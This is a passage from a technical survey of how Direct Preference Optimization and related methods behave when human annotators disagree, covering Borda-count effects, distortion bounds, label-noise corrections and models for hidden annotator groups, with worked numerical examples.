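The approach also depends heavily on the quality of the judge. If nobody compared C with A, a general preference model has to infer the result, as DPO does, and a wrong inference changes the equilibrium. If the data imply that 80% of people prefer A to C, the game has a clear winner and the policy always answers A. A biased judge can cause the opposite error by producing cycles that are absent from people's preferences. With a judge like GPT-3.5-Turbo, the policy might mix three answers only because the judge's verdicts depended on the order in which it read them. Xu and colleagues found that averaging over both orders reduced intransitive judgements for GPT-4-Turbo but slightly increased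 them for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

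## Whose preference does DPO learn when people disagree?

When people disagree, DPO can go wrong even if every annotator is consistent and the majorities form no cycle. With only two answers, a cycle is impossible, but the pooled labels can still favour the answer that is worse for the group on average, because some people care about the choice more than others.

### Pooling strong and weak preferences

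Suppose that 60% of users value answer A above answer B by 2 units, and the other 40% value B above A by 4 units. Each user chooses according to a personal Bradley-Terry model, so these units are reward gaps. A user in the larger group picks A with probability $\sigma(2)$, or 88%, and a user in the smaller group picks it with probability $\sigma(-4)$, or 1.8%. In a dataset that mixes their labels, A wins

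$$0.6 \times 0.881 + 0.4 \times 0.018 \approx 53.6\%$$

of the comparisons. The average value of A minus that of B is $0.6 \times 2 - 0.4 \times 4 = -0.4$, so B is better on average.

DPO fits the pooled share, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.14 in favour of A. If the reference model gives both answers the same probability, the optimal DPO policy produces A with probability 54% at $\beta = 1$ and 81% at $\beta = 0.1$. A policy that maximised average value under the same KL penalty would produce A with probability 40% and 2%, respectively.

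This happens because the logistic function flattens as preferences get stronger. Someone who prefers B by 4 units already picks it 98% of the time, so a stronger preference can hardly change the labels.

| How strongly the 40% prefer B | Share of labels for A | Average value of A minus B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 63.6% | +0.8 |
| 2 units | 57.6% | +0.4 |
| 4 units | 53.6% | −0.4 |
| 10 units | 52.8% | −2.8 |

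How strongly people feel affects the labels only up to a point. However much the smaller group cares, most labels still favour A.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, trace the error to a single step in DPO's derivation. If $\Delta_u$ is the reward gap for a user of type $u$, DPO needs the approximation

$$\mathbb{E}_u[\sigma(\Delta_u)] \approx \sigma(\mathbb{E}_u[\Delta_u]).$$

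The left side is the share of labels in the data, and the right side is the share that the average gap would produce. The two are equal when everyone has the same gap, but in the example they are 54% and 40%.

### The Borda count

With more than two answers, DPO's result also depends on which other answers each one is compared with. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied preference data with hidden context, meaning anything that influences a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity. They proved that standard Bradley-Terry training on such data ranks answers by their Borda count, the average rate at which an answer wins against the others.

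The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. When training has converged, the fitted scores satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(y'))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[P(y \succ y')\big]$$

for every answer $y$, where $y'$ is a random answer from the data and $P$ is the real preference rate. The right side is the Borda count. The left side is the win rate that the scores predict, and it increases with $r(y)$, so a higher Borda count must go with a higher score. The equation itself goes back to work by Ernst Zermelo in 1929.

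Shirali and colleagues extended the result to DPO. With unlimited data, DPO's implicit rewards rank answers in the same order as their Borda counts, so the answer with the highest count gains most relative to the reference model.

The Borda count can disagree with a clear majority. Suppose that users choose without any noise and have these rankings:

| Share of users | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
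|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | A | B | C |
| 40% | B | C | A |

A beats both B and C by 60% to 40%, so a majority prefers it in both comparisons. Its Borda count is 60%. B loses to A but beats C unanimously, which gives it a Borda count of 70%. If the reference model assigns equal probability to the three answers, the optimal DPO policy gives B a probability of 51% at $\beta = 1$ and 95% at $\beta = 0.1$. The Nash methods of the previous section would always give A.

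Many people would consider B a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count rewards broad acceptability, and mention the classic complaint that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

C's role is harder to defend. Everyone prefers B to C, so C is never a serious candidate, but how often it appears in the data decides whether A or B wins. The outcome therefore depends on the mix of comparisons, as it does with cyclic preferences. If C appears less than half as often as each of the others, A has the higher Borda count.

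Language models make this problem worse because they tend to produce many versions of the same answer. Ten paraphrases of C in the dataset would count as ten extra answers that everyone ranks below B. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, which gives answers less weight in the loss when they have many near-copies. It provably keeps the scores stable when someone adds another paraphrase, but developers first have to choose a measure of how similar two answers are.

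Shirali and colleagues tested how much the mix of answers matters with real opinions, using 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much different groups of respondents valued each option, then calculated Borda counts for different sampling frequencies. Changing these frequencies could change the ranking on 306 questions (20%) and the top option on 136. For half of those 306 questions, moving 23% of the sampling probability between options was enough to change the ranking. Because the study used survey options with estimated values rather than chatbot answers, the 20% is only a rough guide to how often DPO data would have the same problem.

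If we assume that every answer can have any score, an answer that everyone prefers to another always gets the higher reward. Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Ge and others that this can fail when the reward is a linear function of fixed features. The model may then rank a pair incorrectly despite unanimous labels, because that ranking lets it fit other comparisons better.

### Incentives to misreport

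Voting theorists have long known that voters can gain by voting insincerely under the Borda count, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators who want to influence a model have the same incentive. In the example, the 60% who like A best can make A win by pretending to prefer C to B. If all of them do so, B's Borda count falls from 70% to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins with an unchanged 60%. A also wins if only slightly more than a third of them lie.

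A single annotator among hundreds has little influence and may not care about the result. Misreporting is a greater risk when a developer collects feedback from the public and an organised group can submit many labels. Kim and colleagues proved that neither unregularised RLHF nor Nash learning limits a group's influence in proportion to its size. Under both methods, part of the population can sometimes misreport its preferences to make its favourite answer certain.

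### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem of hidden context with a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families. Their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grant less often, which spares most users a minor inconvenience but seriously harms the students who need the money.

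The paper also gives a formula that explains why their need counts for so little. The Borda count of an answer $a$ is the share of answers that a person values less than $a$, averaged over all people. It uses only the position of an answer in each person's ranking, so an answer that would change someone's life counts the same as one that is slightly better than the rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this can also be an advantage, because a system that catered to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

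Disagreement is harmless when people's values for an answer differ from the average only by random noise, and the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every answer. The Borda count and the average value then produce the same ranking. Ordinary labelling mistakes may nearly satisfy this assumption. It fails when an identifiable group cares much more about one particular answer, as with the Pell Grant.

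Siththaranjan and colleagues detected hidden context by training reward models that output a distribution of scores for each answer. One version predicts a mean and a variance, and the other assigns a probability to each of several fixed score levels. A wide distribution suggests that the answer's value depends on who judges it or which instructions they follow. Developers can inspect these answers, or use a low percentile of the distribution as the reward to penalise answers that some annotators would strongly dislike.

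They tested the method on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which raters judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The reward models had no information about which criterion applied to a pair. The test measured how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one in response to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

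| Reward model | Training labels | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Score levels, using the average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Score levels, using the 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The new model did worse than the standard one when the team used its average score, so the improvement came from using the distribution cautiously. The method also detected the mixture. In the mean-and-variance version, differences between answers accounted for 53% of the variation in scores on the combined data, compared with 89% and 77% on the separate halves.

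The experiment used two sets of instructions, a simpler hidden context than a population with many different values. It tested reward models, not chatbots trained with them. The method cannot be applied directly to DPO because DPO's implicit reward is a single number for each answer.

### What comparisons cannot reveal

A better loss function cannot solve the problem if the labels are anonymous. The 53.6% in the first example could also come from a population in which everyone slightly prefers A, by 0.14 units. A would then be the better answer on average, whereas in the original example it is the worse one. Because the data would be identical, no method can be right in both cases.

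Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a version of this result for people who always choose the answer they value more. Shirali and colleagues proved it for any smooth relation between values and choices. One of their proofs replaces any population with one in which a small group has much stronger preferences and everyone else is indifferent. If all users prefer answer A by 1 unit, 73% of labels favour it. If 1% prefer it by 100 units and the rest do not care, the average preference is the same but only 50.5% of labels favour A. As the group shrinks and its preferences strengthen to keep the average fixed, the share of labels favouring A approaches the 50% expected from coin tosses.

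Comparisons of two answers also hide how many different sets of preferences users have. Suppose half of the users rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50-50, as it would if all users were indifferent and answered at random. Asking each user to rank all three answers would reveal the difference, because the divided users would give only two of the six possible rankings, while indifferent users would give all six equally often.

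Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis generalise this point in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (2025). According to Halpern and colleagues' summary, one comparison per annotator is not enough to distinguish general indifference from an even split between strong opposing preferences, even if values are linear in known features. Two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the distribution of types, under mild conditions on its structure. Another group obtained a similar result for annotators who choose the best of three answers. Ranking all three gives even more information, since it implies a choice for every pair.

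An even split may also mean that many annotators saw no difference but had to pick an answer. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies when data can distinguish such forced choices from lasting differences between people. Annotators could report ties instead, but the standard DPO loss requires a preferred answer in each pair.

### What annotator information is worth

Shirali and colleagues examine how much a developer would need to know about annotators to recover the average reward. The least demanding option is to record which labels come from the same person. If people differ in lasting ways, one label helps to predict that person's next one, and the strength of this connection gives an estimate of $V$, the variance of the reward gap across people. A corrected version of DPO then predicts the share of labels as

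$$\sigma(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(h)\,V,$$

where $h$ is the difference between the implicit rewards and $\sigma''$ is the second derivative of the logistic function. Ordinary DPO uses only the first term.

The correction is most accurate when people's reward gaps are close together, but in the first example they are far apart, at +2 and −4. For the true average gap of −0.4, ordinary DPO predicts that 40% of labels favour A, and the corrected formula predicts 61%. The real figure is 54%, so the correction roughly halves the error but overshoots.

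With more information, the policy that is optimal for the average reward can be recovered exactly, for example if the population consists of equally common types and one annotator of each type labels every pair. When these annotators all agree, the odds that they chose A rather than B depend only on the sum of their reward gaps, and therefore on the average. A slightly modified DPO loss that uses only unanimous pairs converges to the optimal policy for that average.

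This wastes most of the labels. The population in the first example corresponds to five types, three with a gap of +2 and two with a gap of −4. All five annotators would agree on only about one pair in 540. When they did, they would choose B about 7 times as often as A, which correctly implies an average gap of −0.4. Shirali and colleagues proved that, with more than three types, any loss that always finds the right policy and depends on the answers only through their probabilities under the two models must ignore every pair on which the types disagree.

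An experiment tested the unanimous-pairs loss on Llama-3-8B with prompts and answers from HH-RLHF. The labels came from three simulated types of user: one preferred long texts, one short and one medium-length. The implicit reward of ordinary DPO agreed with the average reward on 67.4% of test pairs, and the new loss raised this to 71.7%. For explicit reward models, the figure rose from 89.6% to 93.9%. The comparison favours the new method because the researchers kept drawing labels for each pair until all three types agreed. With a fixed labelling budget, the new method would have had far fewer pairs to train on.

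The team's practical suggestion is to train a separate reward model for each type of annotator, which gives up the main convenience of DPO. Developers can then average the models' scores, use the average to relabel the data and run DPO on the new labels. This uses every label, but developers must know which type each annotator belongs to.

### How much welfare can a method lose?

These results show that DPO can choose the wrong answer. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how bad that answer can be, using a concept from voting theory called distortion. A method's distortion is the highest average value any allowed policy could achieve, divided by the average value the method achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 4 means that users may get only a quarter of the value they could have had.

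In the paper's model, each person assigns every answer $y$ a value $u(y)$ between 0 and 1, and prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(k(u(y)-u(y')))$. A larger $k$ means people more reliably choose the answer they value more. (The paper writes $k$ as $\beta$, but it is unrelated to DPO's $\beta$.) At $k = 5$, a person picks the best possible answer over the worst 99.3% of the time.

If each person labels one pair, every method has a distortion of at least

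$$D_k = \frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

when there are many possible answers. At $k = 5$, this is about 2.5. The proof constructs a population whose labels contain no information. Suppose that 1% of people value answer A at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 99% value A at 0 and every other answer at about 0.004. The strong preference of the few balances the weak preference of the many, so every comparison splits 50-50. A is worth 2.5 times as much on average as any other answer, but no method can tell which answer it is.

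The methods compare as follows, with DPO and RLHF sharing a row because they are equivalent in this model.

| Method | Worst case without a penalty for leaving the reference model | Worst case with a limit on KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one label per person | At least $D_k$ | At least $D_k$ |
| Nash learning | $D_k$ | $D_k$ |
| RLHF and DPO | Between about $k$ (for large $k$) and $D_k^2$ | Grows at least exponentially with $k$ |

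Nash learning is therefore the best possible method by this measure. DPO without a penalty is guaranteed to have a distortion of at most 6.4 at $k = 5$.

The exponential result depends on a mismatch between the preference data and the reference model. In the proof, nearly all comparisons involve a popular answer C, and hardly any compare A with B directly. Although A is far more valuable than B on average, a small minority loves B, so B beats C slightly more often than A does and DPO gives B the higher score. This would not matter if the policy could choose C, but the reference model almost never produces C and the KL limit keeps it rare. The policy therefore has to choose between A and B, the pair that the scores fit worst, and it chooses B.

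Gölz and colleagues leave open whether such large losses are possible when the compared answers come from the reference model, as they often do in practice. If the two answers in a pair are not sampled independently, the distortion of RLHF and DPO has no upper limit, even for a fixed $k$.

Worst-case bounds do not predict which method will do better on ordinary data. In the first example, Nash learning without a penalty always gives A because A has a 54% majority, so it gives the same wrong answer as DPO. Its advantage is that such errors never do more harm than the information in the labels makes unavoidable.

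### Is average value the right target?

So far, the case against DPO has relied on the assumption that a model should maximise average value, which not everyone accepts. The next table applies several aims to the first example. Each group's less preferred answer is set at 0, so the larger group values A at 2 and the smaller group values B at 4.

| Aim or method | Probability of A | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Average value |
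|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | 100% | 2.0 | 0 | 1.20 |
| Maximise the average | 0% | 0 | 4.0 | 1.60 |
| Represent groups proportionally | 60% | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.36 |
| Help the worst-off group most | 67% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.33 |
| DPO at beta 1 | 54% | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.39 |
| DPO at beta 0.1 | 81% | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.28 |

Maximising the average gives the majority nothing, which few people would consider fair if they had to share one chatbot. It also requires a common scale for everyone's values. In these models, the scale comes from how consistently people choose. The smaller group, for example, has a gap of 4 because its members pick B 98% of the time. A careful annotator therefore counts for more than a careless one who cares just as much about the outcome. DPO tends to discount strong preferences, which unintentionally offers some protection against this.

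Shirali and colleagues defend the average on technical grounds. Comparisons show how much more a person values one answer than another, but not how much they value either one. A sensible aim should therefore give the same result if the same amount is added to all of a person's values. They proved that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of people's rewards meet this requirement. Helping the worst-off group doesn't meet it, because if the 40% valued both answers 3 units more, their choices would stay the same, but the larger group would always be the worst off, and the best policy under this aim would be to give A every time.

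This is a strong objection to inferring who is worst off from comparisons alone. It is weaker if developers have other evidence about people's circumstances, such as which students need financial aid. Shirali and colleagues consider the choice of aim a social and political question, and accept that a policymaker may want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

Proportional representation avoids comparing the strength of people's feelings. Its simplest form picks a person at random and gives that person's favourite answer, so each answer's probability equals the share of people who rank it first. Kim and colleagues show that no method can do this exactly from pairwise preference rates alone. For example, the two populations in the ranking example both split 50-50 on every pair but require different probabilities. If half of the people rank A, B, C and half rank C, B, A, the probabilities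 for A, B and C should be 50%, 0% and 50%, but if all six rankings are equally common, they should be one third each.

Kim and colleagues instead work out which population shares are compatible with the observed rates and choose a policy that guarantees every group at least a certain fraction of its proportional share. Their version of proportionality counts only first choices. In the earlier example with three answers, exact proportionality would give A 60% of the time, even though 40% of the population rank A last and everyone ranks B first or second.

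## How often do annotators disagree, and can training allow for it?

The examples so far used assumed splits of opinion between two answers. Some developers measure the real split by paying several people to judge the same pair, and have found that disagreement is common. How training should handle it depends on whether the dissenting labels are mistakes or reflect what some people want.

### Measured agreement

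*PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about how AI agents handle private information, reports that two annotators preferred the same answer 78.1% of the time. In *TaP* (2025), where annotators could also choose a tie, agreement was nearly 80% on 300 pairs. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people relabelled verified pairs without help from a language model and matched the original labels 81% of the time on one group of tasks and 76% on another.

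Two annotators who choose at random between two options agree half the time, so many researchers report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.61 in PrivacyAlign. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found lower values in two general chatbot datasets, 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. They used a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily.

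Published agreement values can be far higher because developers remove disagreement before releasing the data. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for over 40,000 pairs, each with three to five annotators. For each pair, they kept the three labels that agreed most, and they dropped the pair if even those three were far apart. This filter would make almost any data look consistent, since at least three of five annotators would always agree on one of two answers even if they chose by tossing coins.

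The same filter affects tests on the released data. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often one HelpSteer3 annotator agreed with the others on the same pair. Agreement was 3.65 percentage points higher when the others had a strong preference than when they had a weak one. Agreement on the strong pairs was already 100%, so the difference could hardly have been larger.

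### Why annotators disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual labels behind MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000 pairs with three to five). They counted a pair as divided if annotators preferred different answers, unless all the preferences were slight. This was true of 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. On 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators strongly preferred one answer while others strongly preferred the other.

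The team then read 100 divided pairs from each dataset and sorted the apparent causes into ten categories. A pair can have more than one cause, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Apparent cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The task is underspecified | 20% | 22% |
| Style: length | 38% | 44% |
| Style: format | 20% | 32% |
| Style: aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
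| Style: complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on grounds of safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal on grounds of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Factual errors or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement. For example, when asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53. Underspecified tasks also led to disagreement. When asked to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, one model described itself and the other began a role-play. The team estimates that style or underspecification played a part in over 75% of disagreements, and concludes that most disagreements come from personal preferences rather than annotator error.

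This conclusion is plausible but indirect, because the researchers inferred the causes from the texts and did not ask the annotators. When three of the researchers independently labelled 50 further pairs from each dataset, their agreement on the causes had a kappa of just under 0.6. And although a large difference in length can explain why two people disagree, it doesn't show that either would make the same choice again.

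### How reward models score divided pairs

Ideally, a reward model would give the two answers in a divided pair similar scores. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this with reward models built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One model learned to predict the combined HelpSteer2 ratings, which run from 1 to 5. The scores it gave the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most saw a tie. The average difference was 1.22 on divided pairs and 1.34 on strongly divided ones.

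The team also measured how well the size of the gap identifies divided pairs, by calculating how often a randomly chosen divided pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Chance would give a score of 0.5. Bradley-Terry reward models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, so the divided pair had the larger gap slightly more often. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority label made little difference.

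Models that predict a mean and a variance for each answer did better, scoring 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. They were just as accurate as ordinary models at predicting which answer people chose. The improvement is modest, and a developer who used such a model to find pairs that divide annotators would still miss many. The experiments did not include DPO, but standard DPO fits the same Bradley-Terry formula as the ordinary models to the same kind of data, so it probably shares their weakness.

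When a language model supplies the labels, disagreement among people may disappear before training starts. With a widely used judging prompt, a language model picked a winner on 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs where annotators disagreed and 73.1% of the pairs where they agreed. When people disagreed about whether a model should comply with a request or refuse it, the judge chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18% of the time.

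### Error or lasting difference?

Suppose 80% of labels favour answer A over answer B. Everyone might prefer A but pick B by mistake 20% of the time, or 80% of people might always prefer A and the other 20% always prefer B.

| | Everyone prefers A, with 20% mistakes | 80% prefer A, 20% prefer B, no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of labels for A | 80% | 80% |
| Two different people agree | 68% | 68% |
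| The same person repeats their choice | 68% | 100% |

Asking the same people again can show whether dissenting labels are mistakes or reflect a lasting minority preference, which collecting more labels from new people cannot do. If the labels are mistakes, near certainty about A is the right result. If they reflect a lasting preference, it is better to find out which answer each user wants.

Few datasets include repeated judgements by the same person. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies how chatbots should use stored information about a user, ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, the overall figure could easily be ten points too high or too low. Even so, it suggests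 that much of the disagreement between people could arise because each person is inconsistent.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found similar inconsistency when annotators gave scores from 0 to 100. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. When annotators rated the harmfulness of two prompts with the same meaning but different wording, 16.7% of the scores differed by more than 30 points. Comparing two answers may be easier than scoring one, so preference pairs could be more reliable.

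The mistakes do not simply cancel out. Annotators who were more consistent than the median rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average than the rest, and removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues also describe a problem that repeating questions cannot detect. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both will be perfectly consistent. Clearer instructions would then help more than any change to the training.

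### How much harm do random errors do?

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analysed two kinds of error for DPO and related losses. In one, every label has the same probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong. In the other, errors are more likely when the answers are close in quality. They proved that a model trained for a limited number of steps can still rank nearly all new pairs correctly if the flip rate satisfies

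$$\epsilon \le \frac12 - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of labels and $\gamma$ measures how tightly the examples cluster around two typical cases. The square root is 0.21 for 100 labels and 0.03 for 10,000, so with enough clear-cut data the tolerable flip rate approaches 50%. At exactly 50%, the labels contain no information and the expected error is one half.

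Im and Li tested the theory by training Llama-3.1-8B on statements that match or contradict a personality trait, at a range of flip rates. As the theory predicts, the decline in accuracy depended on how separable the two sets of statements were. Answers to open-ended prompts are rarely so easy to separate. The theorem also doesn't cover whether a model writes good answers, which takes more than ranking pairs correctly.

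### Label smoothing and robust DPO

Label smoothing, also known as conservative DPO, treats every label as if it had a fixed chance $\epsilon$ of being wrong. If $h$ is the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected answer, the loss for one pair becomes

$$-(1-\epsilon)\log\sigma(h) - \epsilon\log\sigma(-h).$$

The smoothed loss is lowest when $\sigma(h) = 1-\epsilon$, or $h = \ln\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}$. If we assume that 10% of labels are flipped, the target for the implicit reward gap $h$ is $\ln 9$, about 2.2. Without smoothing, a pair with a single label has no finite target. Even with smoothing, the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the reference model's odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion.

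When a pair has several labels, developers can use the observed share of votes instead of an assumed rate. A vote of three to one gives a target of $\ln 3$, about 1.1. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) calculates shares this way for reward models, counting a tie as half a vote for each side. It discards evenly split pairs, although people disagree most on these.

Smoothing makes the model less confident but does not undo the errors. If 80% of people prefer A and a random 10% of labels are wrong, the share of labels for A is $0.8\times0.9 + 0.2\times0.1 = 74\%$. Smoothing mixes in another 10% of reversed labels, which moves the target further from 80%.

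Robust DPO subtracts the expected effect of the errors instead. It replaces the ordinary loss $\ell(h) = -\log\sigma(h)$ with

$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\ell(h) - \epsilon\,\ell(-h)}{1-2\epsilon}.$$

The average of this loss over random label flips at rate $\epsilon$ equals the loss on correct labels. At a flip rate of 10%, its two terms have weights of 1.125 and −0.125.

| Training method | Share for A that it fits | Reward gap |
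|---|---|---|
| DPO on correct labels | 80% | 1.39 |
| DPO on labels with 10% errors | 74% | 1.05 |
| Label smoothing on the same labels | 69% | 0.81 |
| Robust DPO on the same labels | 80% | 1.39 |

Robust DPO requires a known flip rate. If a developer assumed 20% in this example, the method would fit a share of 90%. The negative weight is also risky when each pair has only one label, because the loss then falls without limit as the gap grows.

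### Weighting labels by reliability

Both methods treat every label as equally suspect. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each label its own weight $w$ between 0 and 1, and model the probability of the reported choice as

$$w\,\sigma(h) + (1-w)\,\sigma(-h).$$

A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, 0.5 makes the training ignore the label, and 0 reverses the label. The algorithm first trains with DPO, then lowers the weights of labels that clearly contradict the model, and trains again. A penalty keeps the weight at exactly 1 for labels consistent with the model.

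Luo and colleagues proved that it is hard to tell from a single label whether it is wrong. If the true reward gap between two answers is $d$, and correct and flipped labels are equally likely beforehand, even the best test misclassifies a label with probability $1/(1+e^{|d|})$. This error rate is 20% for a gap of $\ln 4$ and 50% for equally good answers.

They tested the method on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using 19,852 comparisons with some labels flipped at random. The next table gives win rates, as scored by a reward model, against a model trained with DPO on the original labels. Smoothing and robust DPO used the true flip rate.

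| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Label smoothing | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Robust DPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Reliability weighting | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Smoothing did worse than plain DPO and robust DPO did better, as in the worked example. The two methods that correct individual labels did not get worse as errors increased, but this may not be because they found the errors. Reliability weighting flagged only 30% to 31% of the flipped labels, and at least half of the labels it flagged had not been flipped. PLC-DPO, which blends each label with its reverse according to the model's own reward gap, adjusted flipped pairs no more than correct ones, yet its win rates were almost the same as those of reliability weighting. Both methods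 also beat DPO when no errors were added.

Smoothing looks less harmful in tests without added errors. In *RE-PO*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on automatically labelled data and measured length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Compared with standard DPO, smoothing raised the win rate by 1.2 points on Mistral and 0.5 on Llama, while robust DPO lowered it by 0.4 and 3.5 points respectively.

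Their own method estimates a reliability for each annotator. Suppose the current model gives a reported preference a 20% chance of being right. If the annotator is right 90% of the time, the chance that the label is correct rises to 69%, but if the annotator is right 60% of the time, it rises to just 27%. Training uses these updated probabilities as weights, and each annotator's new reliability is the average of the probabilities for their labels.

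Cao and colleagues tested this on MultiPref's 227 real annotators. The win rate rose from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama. But the method assumes that each pair has one true preference. An annotator who consistently likes short answers when most others like long ones will look unreliable, and training may reverse that person's labels. AlpacaEval doesn't measure this harm, because its score comes from a single language-model judge, not the annotators who disagreed.

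*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) adds ties to the DPO loss so that equally good answers need not be ranked. In one version, an answer wins with probability $\sigma(h-\ln 3)$, where $h$ is its reward minus the other answer's, so two answers with equal rewards tie half the time. Training on a pair labelled as a tie brings the two rewards closer. Adding nearly tied pairs to the data made ordinary DPO worse at translation and summarisation, but the new versions could use them without this decline. The ties were identified from automatic scores rather than by annotators.

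### Models for hidden groups

Methods that allow for lasting differences between annotators have been tested less often on real disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues point out that earlier work mostly simulated disagreement, using features and frequencies that the researchers chose. A dataset described as having several annotators may have no human ones. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which have human labels, but also PersonalLLM, whose "annotators" are reward models.

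A mixture method assumes that the population consists of a few hidden types and trains one model for each. It alternates between estimating each annotator's type from their labels and training each model on the labels that probably belong to its type. In the previous section's first example, 60% of users preferred A by 2 units and 40% preferred B by 4. Someone who picks B once has an 85% chance of belonging to the smaller group, and picking B on a second such question raises the chance to 98%. The method therefore depends on several labels from each person.

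Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, select models without estimating annotator types. Their algorithm starts with many candidate models and puts the preference labels in random order. It keeps the candidates that satisfy the first label, then those that also satisfy the second, and so on, skipping any label that no remaining candidate satisfies. Repeating this with new orders selects models that suit different sets of compatible preferences. They tested it on simulated robot tasks and on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness judgements.

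The proof that this method can recover each group's best model assumes labels without errors. With real data, the method can treat a mistaken label as a genuine preference and, if the label comes early in the order, eliminate a good model. Reliability weighting has the opposite problem, since it can discount genuine preferences as errors. The method also requires developers to train several models and decide which one each user gets.

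### Protecting the worst-off group

If developers know which group each annotator belongs to, they can train one model to do as well as possible for the group it fits worst. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) minimises the largest of the groups' DPO losses. Because this can reduce average performance, it also offers a compromise,

$$(1-\chi)\sum_g \mu_g\,\mathcal{L}_g + \chi\,\max_g \mathcal{L}_g,$$

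where $\mathcal{L}_g$ is the DPO loss on group $g$'s data, $\mu_g$ is the group's weight and $\chi$ sets the balance between the average and the worst case.

Worst-group training may give disappointing results when two groups disagree directly. In the example with gaps of 2 and −4, ordinary DPO has a loss of 0.64 on the larger group's labels and 0.76 on the smaller group's. Worst-group training makes both losses 0.69 by setting the reward gap between A and B to zero. The model then keeps the reference model's odds, as it does with a balanced cycle, so the smaller group gains nothing if those odds already favour A.

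Worst-group training helps more when the groups' preferences are compatible but one group has little data, because it gives that group's pairs more weight. Even then, a group's loss may be high only because its labels contain many errors, which extra training cannot fit.

### Separate objectives

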